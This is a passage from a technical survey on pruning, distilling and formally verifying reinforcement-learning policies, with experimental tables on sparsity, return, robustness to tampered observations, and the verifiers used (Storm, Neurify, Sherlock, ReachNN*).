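Better value learning raised the return of the policy with a random fixed mask by 24 points, and letting the mask change added another 16. So a policy that fails to learn at a given size may be large enough for the task but have a poor critic, as Mastikhina and colleagues also found with small actors. The critic's size doesn't affect verification.

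### What a 400-fold reduction consists of

Ivanov and colleagues reported reductions in network size of up to 400-fold, the same ratio that PoPS reached on CartPole. Their network was sparse and stored its weights less precisely, while PoPS produced a small dense network. Deleting 99% of the weights gives a factor of 100, and storing each remaining weight in 8 bits instead of 32 (quantization) gives another factor of 4.

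For the simulated robots, they trained actors with two hidden layers of 256 neurons using SAC, another actor-critic algorithm. They pruned gradually during the middle 60% of training and added a final period of training at 8-bit precision. The Atari agents used DQN. The table shows the largest reductions they found without a significant loss of performance.

| Tasks | Weights removed | Reduction from pruning | With 8-bit weights |
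|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Swimmer (simulated robots) | 99% | 100-fold | 400-fold |
| Most other simulated robots | 98% | 50-fold | 200-fold |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 80% | 5-fold | 20-fold |
| Four Atari games, standard convolutional network | 80% | 5-fold | 20-fold |
| Four Atari games, deeper residual network | 95% | 20-fold | 80-fold |

These ratios include only the weights' values, although a sparse network also has to store each weight's position. They also don't show the number of neurons. The Hopper actor has about 70,000 weights, so keeping 1% leaves about 700 weights for 512 hidden neurons. Some of those neurons have probably lost every connection on one side, but the sparsity figure doesn't show how many. Quantization removes no neurons, and Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard even when weights can take only three values.

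Lu and colleagues obtained much worse results when they removed whole neurons from finished agents. They tested five training algorithms on five simulated robots and looked for the largest cut, between 5% and 70%, that preserved at least 90% of the return. About 40% of the agents could not meet that threshold with a cut of more than 5%. The return of an Ant agent trained with PPO fell from 1,564 to 263 after a 5% cut, while three agents that had to make a humanoid stand up still met the threshold after a 70% cut. Eight-bit precision also reduced returns. The SAC agent for HalfCheetah scored 10,460 at full precision, 6,164 when trained for 8 bits, and at most 3,104 when they converted the finished network to 8 bits.

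The two sets of pruning results are compatible, since Ivanov and colleagues deleted single weights in hundreds of small steps while the agent was still learning. Some of the agents Lu and colleagues pruned were also poor before pruning. Their PPO agent for Hopper had a return of 21, compared with 3,593 for the TD3 agent, so the PPO agent's tolerance for pruning means little. The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that researchers reset and train again. Pruning a finished policy does not test it, so these results do not support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the hypothesis fails for deep reinforcement learning.

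### Sparse training of larger agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied pruning to much larger agents. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Guenter and Sideris, 2025) removes whole neurons during training. Each neuron has a random switch. Training raises the probability that the switch is on if the neuron is useful, while a penalty for network size lowers it. When the probability gets close to zero, the algorithm deletes the neuron.

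They started from SAC agents with an added feature network, which learns to predict the next observation and passes its features to the actor and critic. The table shows the number of parameters needed to run each policy, followed by its score. The pruned column shows results for the middle of three penalty settings.

| Task | Large network | Pruned network | Small standard SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|
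| HalfCheetah | 1,286,000; 17,299 | 28,000; 16,033 | 74,000; 12,757 |
| Ant | 1,057,000; 7,608 | 73,000; 6,517 | 100,000; 4,974 |
| Hopper | 924,000; 3,699 | 15,000; 3,515 | 71,000; 3,197 |
| Walker2D | 934,000; 5,490 | 67,000; 5,152 | 74,000; 3,998 |

The pruned policies were smaller and performed better than standard SAC agents, but much of their advantage came from a feature network that the standard agents lacked. Small unpruned agents with a feature network did nearly as well as policies pruned with the lightest penalty. On Hopper, the unpruned agent scored 3,548 with 139,000 parameters, and the pruned one scored 3,659 with 55,000. On Ant and Walker2D, the lightly pruned policies scored slightly higher than the unpruned agents but were also larger.

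Ma and colleagues deleted weights at random from agents of about 109 million parameters before training them. On the hardest simulated-robot tasks, these sparse agents earned up to 40% more than dense ones of the same size. With 90% of its weights deleted, such an agent still has about 11 million, more than twice the standard dense agent's 4.5 million. The standard agent got worse at high sparsity.

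A pruned agent's return depends on the pattern of deleted weights as well as their number. In *RNM-TD3*, agents that kept one weight in four earned between 90% and 107% of the dense agents' return. Those that kept one in eight earned 86% on Ant, 72% on HalfCheetah, 58% on Walker2D and 28% on a humanoid. A method that could delete weights anywhere lost nothing on the humanoid at the same overall sparsity, possibly because a rigid pattern can remove the connections between a knee sensor and a leg motor. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best pattern also depends on whether the hidden weights are fixed or learned, even when the networks have equal capacity.

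A policy may use few neurons even without pruning. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights while the later layers learned. After training, the first of those later layers used only 1 to 3 neurons, or 5 to 11 when the game had random delays in its controls. A person could examine so few neurons, but a verifier would still have to handle the 3,136 features they receive from the random layers.

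The largest policy in these experiments controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. *SPAR* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the layers of the policy's language model, cutting that part from 2.34 billion to 0.09 billion parameters and the whole policy from 3.37 billion to 1.12 billion. After supervised retraining, the pruned policy succeeded in 84.6% of simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93.5%, compared with 97.7% for the full policy after the same training, although success fell much further under altered conditions. The reinforcement learning changed only the part that produces movements, not the pruned language model, so the recovery doesn't show that a heavily pruned network can itself learn well from rewards. On a real two-armed robot, a policy pruned less heavily, to 2.02 billion parameters, succeeded in 76 of 120 attempts, compared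 with 85 for the original.

These experiments on larger agents measure return, success, size and speed, and none tests whether people can read the pruned policies or whether a verifier can prove more about them. In an earlier paper, *Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games*, Moniz, Garg and Patra shrank Atari agents to under 3% of their original size and could better identify which parts of the screen an agent focused on, but that improvement came from a pooling layer they added to the network. Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), language models trained with sparse weights performed simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models, whereas *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image classifier made its weights more modular without simplifying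 its computation.

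## Tests of safety and robustness after pruning

A pruned policy can keep a high average return and still fail on rare occasions, yet most pruning experiments treat a cut as harmless if the average holds up. In CartPole, a policy earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the usual pass mark is an average of 195 over 100 runs. If 97 runs last the full 200 steps and the pole falls after 50 steps in the other three, the average is 195.5 and the policy passes. Some violations don't lower the score. A policy that keeps the pole up for all 200 steps scores 200 even if the cart moves faster than an engineer would allow.

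Random testing can miss such failures. If 1% of starting states lead to a violation, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of containing none. Marzari and colleagues argue for verifying policies in general because a policy may be unsafe only under rare conditions. Pruning adds to the concern because a weight that matters only in emergencies may have little effect on average return.

### Finding violations and repairing them

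In *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) searched a pruned CartPole policy for hidden violations of limits on the cart's position, its momentum and the angle of the pole. To prune the policy, they removed a fraction of the weights in one step, and reduced that fraction until the average return over 100 runs reached 195. The resulting policy had 95% of its weights set to zero.

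Bayesian optimisation was used to choose the test runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next test from conditions where the model predicts a violation or its prediction is very uncertain. The search found 37 counterexamples, each a trajectory that broke a limit. This count does not give a failure rate, because the search deliberately targeted weak spots and the paper does not report the total number of runs.

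The repair uses the original policy as a guide:

1. Go backwards through each counterexample, letting the original policy take over from each state in turn, until it can finish the run safely and with a high enough return. This is the recovery state, the last point from which the original could still have prevented the failure.
2. Compare the two policies' actions in all the recovery states, and compute the average squared difference.
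3. Calculate how strongly each weight, including those set to zero, affects that difference.
4. In each layer, restore the original values of the p% of weights with the strongest effect. Increase p until none of the recorded counterexamples fails any more.

Suppose the pole falls at step 60 under the pruned policy. By step 55 it leans too far for the original policy to save it, but the original policy can still recover from step 54. The repair restores old weights to try to correct the pruned policy's action at step 54. It uses one state per failure, whereas DAgger trains on every state the smaller policy reached.

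Restoring about 0.4% of the CartPole policy's weights corrected all 37 runs and left 94.6% of the weights at zero. For Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the final sparsity was only 39.48% and 42.35%. Livne and Cohen shrank their Lunar Lander policy much further, but they retrained it repeatedly. Gangopadhyay and colleagues only deleted and restored weights, and they do not give the sparsity of these two policies before the repair. The lower figures therefore don't show how much sparsity was lost to meet the safety limits.

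The repaired policies passed a test, but this does not prove that they are safe. The search may have missed other violations, and restoring a weight also changes the policy's actions in states that were safe before. Gangopadhyay and colleagues named formal verification as their next goal, and the same group combined it with pruning in a method called PruVer. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes that group's work as focused on reachability, meaning whether a policy can get into particular states. The related *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) distills a large policy into several networks small enough for existing verifiers.

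### Computing the exact probability of a violation

Gross and Spieker's method, VERINTER, computes how likely a pruned policy is to break a safety requirement. It needs a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with set probabilities.

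VERINTER builds this chain by finding the policy's action in the initial state, adding every state that could follow, and repeating this for each new state until there are none left. It then passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of the event in question.

A toy model of medical treatment from Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, is small enough to work out by hand. The policy first chooses between two treatments:

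| Treatment | Survives at once | Needs further treatment | Dies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A patient who needs further treatment then survives with probability 0.8. If the policy chooses A, the patient's survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If pruning changes the choice to B, it falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Storm does the same kind of calculation on much larger chains. Because it accounts for every possible run, it can detect a one-in-a-million failure that sampling would almost certainly miss.

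The requirement can also concern the order of events, such as whether a taxi picks up a passenger before it visits a petrol station. A reward function may not capture such requirements. Engineers write them in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time.

VERINTER measures the effect of pruning by building a new chain for the pruned policy and comparing its probability with the original policy's. Gross and Spieker tested this on a taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel. The original policy, trained with DQN, completed two jobs with probability 1 and never ran out of fuel. In the first layer, they could prune more weights without harming these results by removing the smallest ones than by choosing at random.

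They also pruned other layers and found that no layer was consistently more important for safety than the rest. Heavier pruning did not always do more harm. When about 42% of the first layer was pruned, the probability of completing two jobs was slightly higher than with lighter pruning, though still below the original policy's 100%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a policy is safe at 30% sparsity because it was safe at 40%, and has to check each pruned version.

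### Explaining a policy by removing its inputs

VERINTER can also delete all the weights that leave a single input, so that the policy no longer responds to it. The change in probability then shows how much the safety property depends on that input. Gross and Spieker report the following results:

| Environment | Property | Input removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
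| Taxi | completes two jobs | passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | gets across | px₀ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | has no collision | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | avoids bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 1 |

Removing one input in Avoidance raised the probability of a collision from 32% to 75%. The taxi policy, however, did not need one of the passenger's coordinates. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, class this kind of analysis as a global explanation of the policy. They propose a finer method that collects the states relevant to a safety property and examines which neurons tend to be active together in those states.

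An unchanged probability doesn't prove that the policy ignores the information in a pruned input. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would make the policy much less safe. A large change can be misleading too. Deleting an input's weights has the same effect as fixing that input at zero, so the pruned Avoidance policy acted as if x were always 0. The extra collisions show that the original policy uses x, but some may result from replacing x with 0 rather than another value.

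A gentler test is to make an input less precise. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to maintaining a network of bridges, replaces an input's exact values with a few representative ones and recalculates the probability. If the probability changes little, the policy needs only an approximate value for that input.

Gross used the removal test on a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model groups about 17,000 patient records into 716 clinical states, plus one for admission, and offers 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated that the survival probability in this model ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.51% under the best. The trained policy reached the maximum.

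Removing inputs one at a time showed that the policy relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, a reliance that the survival probability alone did not reveal. A second test, which shuffled each input's values among the states, ranked the same input as most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function, in which case it could fail on patients unlike those in the model. Because the model contains so few distinct patient descriptions, the network may also have used the previous dose to tell them apart.

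Pruning does little to make this kind of verification easier, because Storm checks the Markov chain that results from the policy's actions, not the network itself. The limit is the size of that chain. The sepsis policy has four layers of 512 neurons, and its chain has 717 states and 35,045 transitions. Checking a pruned copy would take about as long unless the copy reached a very different set of states.

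This is also why the method needs a finite model. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so VERINTER could never finish listing its states. Dividing each angle and speed into ranges soon gives too many combinations, and any probability that Storm computed would be exact only for the simplified model.

### A bound on the damage from false sensor readings

A different safety question is how much a policy loses if someone tampers with its observations. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, consider an attacker who can change what the policy observes by at most ε at each step, while the true state stays the same. They compare the policy's expected discounted return without an attack to its return under the worst possible attack, and prove that

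loss from the attack ≤ α × c × L × ε

Here L is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. To calculate it, they compute a number for each layer and multiply these numbers together. For ReLU networks, each layer's number is the smaller of two quantities: the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the square root of its largest row sum times its largest column sum, ignoring minus signs. The factor c converts a change in the network's output into a change in action probabilities. The factor α converts that into lost return:

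α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R

where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, for one step.

Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of the sums in L and leaves the other factors unchanged, so pruning cannot raise the bound. The proof covers feedforward networks that output either probabilities for a discrete set of actions or the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, from which the policy draws its action. It also assumes that the remaining weights keep their values. Retraining can enlarge them and raise the bound.

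Pedley and colleagues conclude that pruning "never makes the policy less robust", but the theorem proves only that the bound cannot get worse. The policy's actual sensitivity can increase. Consider a network with one input x and two identical neurons that cancel out:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0, so an attacker cannot affect it by changing x. Deleting the second neuron's output weight leaves y = ReLU(x), which changes whenever a positive x changes. The limit L falls from 2 to about 1.4, while the true Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1.

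The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything about the robots in the paper's experiments. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a policy's discounted return lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. With the paper's settings for Hopper (ε = 0.075 and a bell curve of width 0.1), the bound falls below 200R only if L is less than about 0.034. Changing the observation by one unit would then move the centre of the bell curve by at most 0.034, and a policy that reacts so little could hardly keep a hopping robot upright. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and offer a tighter one based on the network's steepness near each state, but pruning can make that one worse.

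Even a tight version of the bound would limit only the extra loss caused by an attacker. If an engineer sets every weight to zero, the policy ignores its observations, so tampering with them has no effect and the bound is zero. But the robot falls over even without an attack. Another theorem in the paper accounts for this by adding a term for the return lost through pruning itself. As an engineer deletes more weights, that term tends to grow while the bound on the attacker's damage shrinks.

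The 37 CartPole counterexamples are consistent with the theorem for the same reason. They arose without tampering and broke limits on position, momentum and angle, which the theorem does not cover. A cart could exceed its momentum limit in every run, attacked or not, and still count as perfectly robust if attacks did not reduce its return.

### Pruned robots under attack

Pedley and colleagues also measured how pruned policies perform under attack. They trained PPO policies with two hidden layers of 256 neurons for three simulated robots, and pruned them gradually after the first quarter of training. The training objective included a penalty for large changes in action when observations changed slightly. They compared these policies with ones trained the same way but not pruned.

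The table shows the results of deleting the smallest weights, at the sparsity that gave the best combined return with and without attacks. Each return is a percentage of the unpruned policy's return, averaged over five training runs. The last column is also averaged over different kinds of attack.

| Robot | Best sparsity | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 100% | 126% |
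| HalfCheetah | 90% | 102% | 123% |
| Walker2d | 70% | 133% | 124% |

On average, moderate pruning made the robots more robust without reducing their normal return. For Hopper, the gains were largest against an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible and one designed to reduce the expected return as much as possible. They were smaller and less consistent against an attack designed to minimize the critic's value estimate.

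The best level of sparsity is uncertain. Pedley and colleagues write that HalfCheetah kept its normal return up to about 70% sparsity. They also write that Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%, which is hard to reconcile with a best level of 70% for that robot. They picked each level after seeing the results, which favours levels that did well by chance. Random pruning achieved the highest average return under attack on all three robots, although Pedley and colleagues describe it as the least reliable method.

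The results for the worst training runs were much less encouraging. For each combination of robot and pruning method, the paper reports the return of the worst run under attack, at the sparsity that was best on average for each attack. This return was below the unpruned baseline in 7 of the 12 combinations. On Walker2d, deleting the smallest weights left the worst run with 53% of the baseline return, and a variant of that method left its worst run with 22%. Pedley and colleagues say these figures confirm that the gains do not depend on lucky training runs, but an engineer who trained and pruned a single Walker2d policy could have got one far less robust than the original.

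## Experiments that shrink a network and then verify it

A fair test of whether shrinking a network helps verification runs the same verifier before and after shrinking, with the same properties and time limit. Few researchers have run this test on policies. The most detailed comparisons use image classifiers or driving networks trained on recorded human steering. Verifying a single decision by one of these networks is much like verifying a single decision by a policy, but the results do not extend to closed-loop properties.

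### Fewer neurons or fewer weights

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of pruning on image classifiers in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLUs, and a large one, with hidden layers twice that size, to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, items of clothing. For each problem, a verifier had ten minutes to decide whether changing every pixel of an image by up to 0.1 could make the network misclassify it. They used three verifiers: Marabou, which extends Reluplex; MIPVerify, which turns the question into an optimisation problem; and ERAN, which computes bounds before calling a similar optimiser.

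They removed weights by deleting the smallest ones and retraining. They removed neurons by first training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, then deleting the weakest neurons and retraining. The table sums the results over the three verifiers and both image sets.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Solved, out of 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 113 |
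| Large, 80% of neurons removed | 44 | 19,256 | 88 |
| Small, 50% of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 67 |
| Small, 25% of neurons removed | 83 | 40,482 | 17 |
| Large, 50% of neurons removed | 111 | 48,514 | 1 |
| Small, original | 112 | 52,896 | 1 |
| Small, 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 53 |
| Large, 90% of weights removed | 224 | 11,091 | 9 |
| Large, original | 224 | 110,912 | 1 |

The number of neurons predicts most of these results. Once pruned to 111 neurons, the large network was as hard to verify as the small one with its original 112. Deleting 90% of the small network's weights left fewer weights than deleting 75% of its neurons, yet the verifiers solved less than half as many problems on the weight-pruned network. Guidotti and colleagues explain that each ReLU adds variables and constraints to the optimiser's problem, while deleting a weight mostly saves arithmetic.

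The amount of arithmetic had more effect on running time when ERAN calculated bounds without the optimiser. On the digits, calculating bounds for the small network took 2.12 seconds per image in its original form, 0.40 with 27 neurons and 0.23 with 90% of its weights removed. Sparsity therefore speeds up bound calculation, but it helps less when a verifier must split cases.

The penalty alone produced most of the improvement for two of the three verifiers. Before any deletion, ERAN solved all 80 of its problems on the networks trained with the strongest penalty, and MIPVerify solved 71. After neuron pruning, they solved 79 and 67. Both can discard a ReLU whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, so they didn't need a separate pruning step. Marabou ran into numerical errors on these networks and solved none.

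Neuron pruning also lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4 percentage points at the heaviest setting, while weight pruning lowered it by at most 0.7.

Such differences in accuracy complicate the comparison. Le, Cao and colleagues removed them in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026), another study of classifiers. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *90% Pruning Boosts Robustness of Neural Networks*, they trained small convolutional networks called ResNet4 on images of digits and on NASA images for identifying frost on Mars. They deleted 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights and retrained each network until it was back at 99% accuracy on digits or 84% on frost. They then used the CROWN verifier to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that no small change to the image could alter the network's answer. The verifier succeeded on the most digit images when 40% of the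 weights were gone, and on the most frost images when 70% or more were gone. The researchers do not know why the best pruning level differs between the two datasets.

The number of proofs can rise because the proofs became easier or because more of the properties became true. Guidotti and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by counting both proofs and counterexamples as solved problems.

### Removing layers from a driving network

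In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) built R4V, a tool that removes or narrows a network's layers and then distils the original into the smaller network. One of their test networks, DAVE-2, computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. They wrote ten properties, each requiring the computed angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded angle when no pixel of a given image changes by more than 2. On the original network, the verifier Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" every time.

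They then searched for a version of the network on which Neurify could prove or disprove each property within three hours, and whose outputs had a mean squared difference of less than 0.01 from the original's. For comparison, the original's error against the recorded steering was 0.008.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Difference from original | Neurify's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
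| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved |

In this experiment, depth and layer type mattered more than the number of neurons. Removing two fully connected layers eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons, but ten results changed from unknown to proved and Neurify ran 3.6 times faster. Removing two convolutional layers helped less, although it eliminated nearly four times as many neurons. A likely reason is that bounds loosen from layer to layer, and each neuron in a fully connected layer adds up the errors of every neuron in the layer before it.

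The last row shows that a few properties can be very easy to prove for a network that no longer performs well. The 11-neuron network passed all ten properties in seconds, but its outputs were far from the original's. Even a network that always steered straight ahead would satisfy every property for which the recorded angle was within 10 degrees of straight.

Their second network, DroNet, steers a drone and estimates the probability of a collision. It has over 475,000 neurons, and a verifier called Planet could not settle any of the network's 20 properties within the day allowed for each. Shriver and colleagues removed most of the layers and shrank the input image from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, after which Planet settled three of the properties. This is one of the few cases where compression reduced the number of inputs. It also changed what was being verified, because a small disturbance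 of a 100-pixel image covers different situations from a small disturbance of a 40,000-pixel one.

R4V's distillation took about 11 hours per network. That is worthwhile if verifying the original network gives no answer or if the engineer has many properties to check.

### Splitting a policy into tiny networks

With MAGNets, Dey and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement-learning policies. They replace one policy network with several tiny ones:

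1. Insert a narrow extra layer between the last hidden layer and the output, and train the policy with PPO.
2. Record the states that the policy visits, both during and after training, along with the value of each neuron in the narrow layer.
3. For each of those neurons, train a separate ReLU network with at most 16 hidden neurons to reproduce its value from the state. Skip neurons that always output zero.
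4. Combine the tiny networks' outputs using the original policy's last-layer weights, which gives one linear rule per action.

In MountainCar, the narrow layer had five neurons, one of them always zero. Write m₂ to m₅ for the outputs of the four tiny networks. With rounded coefficients, the scores are:

left = 0.52 − 1.26m₂ − 1.26m₃ + 1.24m₄ − 1.21m₅

nothing = 0.06 − 0.65m₂ − 0.58m₃ − 0.53m₄ + 0.28m₅

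right = −0.65 + 1.29m₂ + 1.01m₃ − 0.93m₄ + 0.92m₅

The next table gives sizes and average returns for all 16 tasks. "One tiny network" is a single student the size of one member of the group, trained with DAgger to imitate the original policy.

| Task | Original parameters | Group: networks × neurons | Group's parameters, share of original | Original return | One tiny network | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
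| CartPole | 1,282 | 2 × 4 | 3.4% | 500 | 97 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 4,803 | 1 × 16 | 3.2% | −61.6 | −70 | −76.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 6,020 | 4 × 16 | 20.5% | 294 | −14 | 281 |
| Lunar Lander | 4,996 | 4 × 8 | 6.1% | 280 | 247 | 260 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 17,922 | 3 × 8 | 1.1% | 251 | −43 | 231 |
| MountainCar | 4,547 | 4 × 16 | 10.8% | −100 | −200 | −99 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 17,025 | 1 × 16 | 0.6% | 93.3 | 0 | 89.2 |
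| Ant | 6,472 | 6 × 8 | 16.0% | 4,533 | 882 | 4,287 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,702 | 4 × 8 | 8.6% | 4,807 | −92 | 4,570 |
| Hopper | 5,123 | 4 × 16 | 15.2% | 1,285 | 837 | 1,303 |
| Humanoid | 29,393 | 8 × 8 | 43.9% | 803 | 290 | 862 |
| Double pendulum | 4,993 | 3 × 8 | 4.4% | 9,336 | 840 | 9,356 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4,545 | 2 × 4 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 5,058 | 3 × 6 | 3.3% | −5.5 | −7 | −5.1 |
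| Swimmer | 4,866 | 4 × 8 | 5.4% | 132 | 68 | 122 |
| Walker2D | 5,702 | 4 × 16 | 18.9% | 2,091 | 477 | 1,898 |

On average the group had about a ninth of the original's parameters, and its return was within 10% of the original's or higher on every task except Acrobot. The single tiny network failed or earned less than half the original's return on ten tasks, and in MountainCar it never reached the hilltop.

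This comparison doesn't show that splitting a policy is better than making it smaller. In MountainCar, the group has 64 neurons in total and the single student has 16. Dey and colleagues did not test a single network with 64 neurons because it would have had many more parameters, and they assumed that anything bigger than a member of the group would be too hard to verify. Yet they put the practical limit of existing verifiers at 300 to 400 neurons, and their original policies had only 64 to 256. They did not try to verify those originals, so the experiment doesn't show whether any shrinking was necessary.

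Small changes in the size of the narrow layer could greatly affect the score. The Hopper policy scored 199 with two neurons in that layer, 274 with three, and 1,274 with four. Some of the original policies were also weak, which may have made them easier to copy. The humanoid's return of 803, for example, is low compared with the 4,540 of Spigler's teacher.

Splitting can also make a verifier's bounds looser. Suppose m₃, m₄ and m₅ are zero in some region and m₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The score for "left" then lies between 0.02 and 0.52, and the score for "nothing" between −0.20 and 0.06. These ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't show which action wins. But "left" outscores "nothing" by 0.46 − 0.61m₂, which is never below 0.21, so "left" always wins. To prove this, the verifier has to bound the difference between the scores instead of each score separately.

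### Why a map of actions is not a closed-loop proof

Dey and colleagues checked their MountainCar policy by dividing the position range into 18 intervals and the velocity range into 14, giving 252 boxes. For each box, the tool Sherlock bounded the tiny networks' outputs and listed the actions the policy might take. Most boxes had one possible action, and a few had several.

They suggest splitting those few boxes until each piece has only one action. Splitting reduces the undecided area, but some pieces will usually remain undecided because the boundary between two actions cuts through boxes unless it happens to follow their edges.

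Such a map can prove a step-wise property, for instance that the car never pushes left in a certain box. It doesn't prove that the car reaches the hilltop. At each step, MountainCar's velocity v and position x change as follows, where a is −1 for left, 0 for nothing and 1 for right:

v′ = v + 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x), x′ = x + v′

Suppose the map gives "right" for the whole box with positions from −0.5 to −0.4 and velocities from 0 to 0.01. A car at −0.5 with zero velocity moves to about −0.499 and is still in the box. A car at −0.4 with a velocity of 0.01 moves to −0.39 and leaves it. A proof that tracks only which box the car is in can't rule out that the car stays in this one forever, although no real car would. A closed-loop verifier has to follow the set of possible states itself, step by step, as Geng and colleagues did for their MountainCar students.

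A map of actions and the equations of motion can be used together to prove that some events never happen. If every possible move from a set of boxes ends inside the same set, a system that starts there will stay there indefinitely. Such a set is called an invariant set.

### Smoother students

A student network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply its output can change with its input, can matter as much as its size. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2019), Fan, Huang and colleagues observed that a controller's Lipschitz constant strongly affects closed-loop verification and that training can control it. They proposed distilling a controller into a student with a lower constant, and Fan and colleagues later offered this as an option in their verifier, ReachNN*.

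ReachNN* replaces the network with a polynomial in each region, because polynomials are easier to combine with the equations of motion. To bound the approximation error, it measures the error at a grid of sample points and uses the Lipschitz constant to bound how much the error can grow between points. The number of points needed grows with the Lipschitz constant raised to the power of the number of state variables, as it does when a verifier covers a region with boxes.

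Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, tested how much a smoother student helps. Their teacher was a weighted mixture of two existing controllers, with weights that a reinforcement-learning policy chose at each step. They distilled it into a plain student and a smooth one. To train the smooth student, they minimised

(largest error when the state shifts by up to Δ) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

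The error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. In practice, the researchers estimated the worst shift from the gradient and applied it to a random share of the training steps. A student that must give nearly the same action at neighbouring states can't be very steep. The second term keeps the weights small.

| System | Lipschitz bound, plain | Lipschitz bound, smooth | Safe starts, plain | Safe starts, smooth | Safe starts under attack, plain | Safe starts under attack, smooth |
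|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, two variables | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Test system, three variables | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| Cart and pole, four variables | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 92.2% | 96.0% |

Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set for the oscillator in about 32 minutes with the smooth student and 11 hours with the plain one, about 20 times as long. The plain student's Lipschitz bound is 2.7 times as large, so with two variables its denser grid of sample points would explain a factor of about seven. Wang and colleagues add that steep networks need more regions and more complicated polynomials. For the three-variable system, the verifier proved 15 steps safe within minutes with the smooth student but crashed after 12 steps with the plain one.

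The smooth student lost almost no performance. However, Wang and colleagues do not report either student's size, so their experiment isolates the effect of smoothness only if the two had the same architecture.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used the same architecture for teacher and student, a seven-layer convolutional classifier. The teacher was trained on images altered to fool it. The student's training loss also included bounds of the kind a verifier computes, which favoured networks with tight bounds. A verifier then had up to ten minutes per image to prove that no change within a set limit could change the network's classification. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at two limits, with proofs covering the first 500 test images.

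| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Withstands known attacks | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

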